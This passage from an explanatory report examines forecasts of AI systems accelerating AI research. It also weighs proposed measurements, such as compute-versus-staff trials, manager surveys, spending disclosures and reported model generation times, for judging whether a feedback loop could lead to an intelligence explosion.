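The experts and superforecasters almost agreed when they assumed that AI could do month-long projects, and both groups still thought a threefold acceleration unlikely. They disagreed more when they assumed that a hypothetical panel of experts had concluded AI could replace human researchers. The experts making forecasts then thought the acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The medians could easily have come out differently, because there were so few participants and their answers to several questions differed by factors of hundreds or more. METR also found signs that some participants had understood the question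 differently.

Fifteen months later, METR estimated that Anthropic's pace was about twice its earlier level, or 1.4 times with other laboratories' models included, as Lorica notes. The pilot used an earlier and probably slower baseline. Epoch AI's public index shows a 1.9-fold speed-up from April 2024. Multiplying METR's figures by that speed-up gives a pace 2.7 to 3.8 times the pilot's baseline.

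If that pace lasted two years, the event that superforecasters gave an 8% chance might well happen. But the multiplication is crude because it combines different models and different versions of the index. The pilot also defined equal performance by economic value, as judged by a panel of experts, and benchmark scores may overstate that value.

Expectations have risen. Cunningham and colleagues cite Jack Clark of Anthropic, who in May 2026 gave a 60% chance that by the end of 2028 an AI system could build its own successor without human help. But his forecast covers only automation, and the pace of progress could still slow down afterwards.

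### Which measurements would help?

The most direct test would vary researchers and compute independently. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give teams randomly chosen amounts of each. One team might get twice the usual staff, another twice the compute, a third both and a fourth neither. This would break the historical link between hiring and buying chips.

Doubling the staff may be too small a change to show how easily labour can substitute for compute. With equal weights on labour and compute, it would raise research effort by 33% if the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, by 41% if it is 1, and by 46% if it is 2. Telling these results apart would take many teams, because luck has a large effect on research. A tenfold increase in labour would multiply effort by 1.8, 3.2 or 4.3 respectively. These results are much easier to tell apart, but few companies would pay for such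 a large increase.

Cunningham and colleagues propose using AI labour instead, which is cheaper and makes tenfold or hundredfold increases practical. But a disappointing result would be hard to interpret, because the team might have run out of compute or the extra agents might have repeated one another's ideas. Neither version could show how researchers would adapt over several years, or whether discoveries made in small experiments would still work in the largest training runs.

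A proposed survey of research managers would be even cheaper. It would ask how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice as much of both. Managers regularly choose between researchers and compute, so their answers would be useful. But METR has found that people answer similar questions about AI's benefits poorly, and no manager has managed a staff that grew a thousandfold.

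A different kind of trial could measure how much research speeds up when models improve, a question on which Cunningham and colleagues found almost no usable evidence. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one index point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic could give each model to randomly chosen researchers and check whether those with the newer one are 15% more productive, the gain the loop would need to sustain itself. Telling a 15% gain from a 9% gain would again require a large trial, and the result would apply only to the step from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8.

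Companies could publish some of the missing data without running any experiments. Chan and colleagues want regulators to consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and AI labour. This would help researchers estimate how fast research effort is growing, and so estimate r. Total spending is harder to use because compute gets cheaper every year while wages do not, so part of any change reflects prices. But the spending shares reflect the current mix of people and chips, and could change a great deal if AI labour became abundant.

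Tadepalli calculates that learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether the model produces an explosion, while learning all five other inputs would remove only 24%. The model leaves out experiment compute, so the real share could be smaller, but efficiency is still a good thing to measure first. Cunningham and colleagues ask for the training compute of models released since 2024 and for measurements at several sizes of training run, which would show how much of the efficiency gain depends on larger runs. Even excellent data of this kind would describe discoveries made while hardware was growing, so it may not show how fast research would advance if hardware stopped growing.

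Ord suggests that governments could require leading laboratories to report their generation times, especially for the main training run and for later reinforcement learning. A steady fall would warn that the feedback loop was speeding up. But a few reports could hardly show whether the times were falling fast enough for a singularity. If the first two generations took 12 and 6 months, a third generation that took 4 months would fit a pattern that never leads to a singularity, while one that took 3 months would fit a pattern that could. Even a clear trend wouldn't show how short a generation could eventually become.
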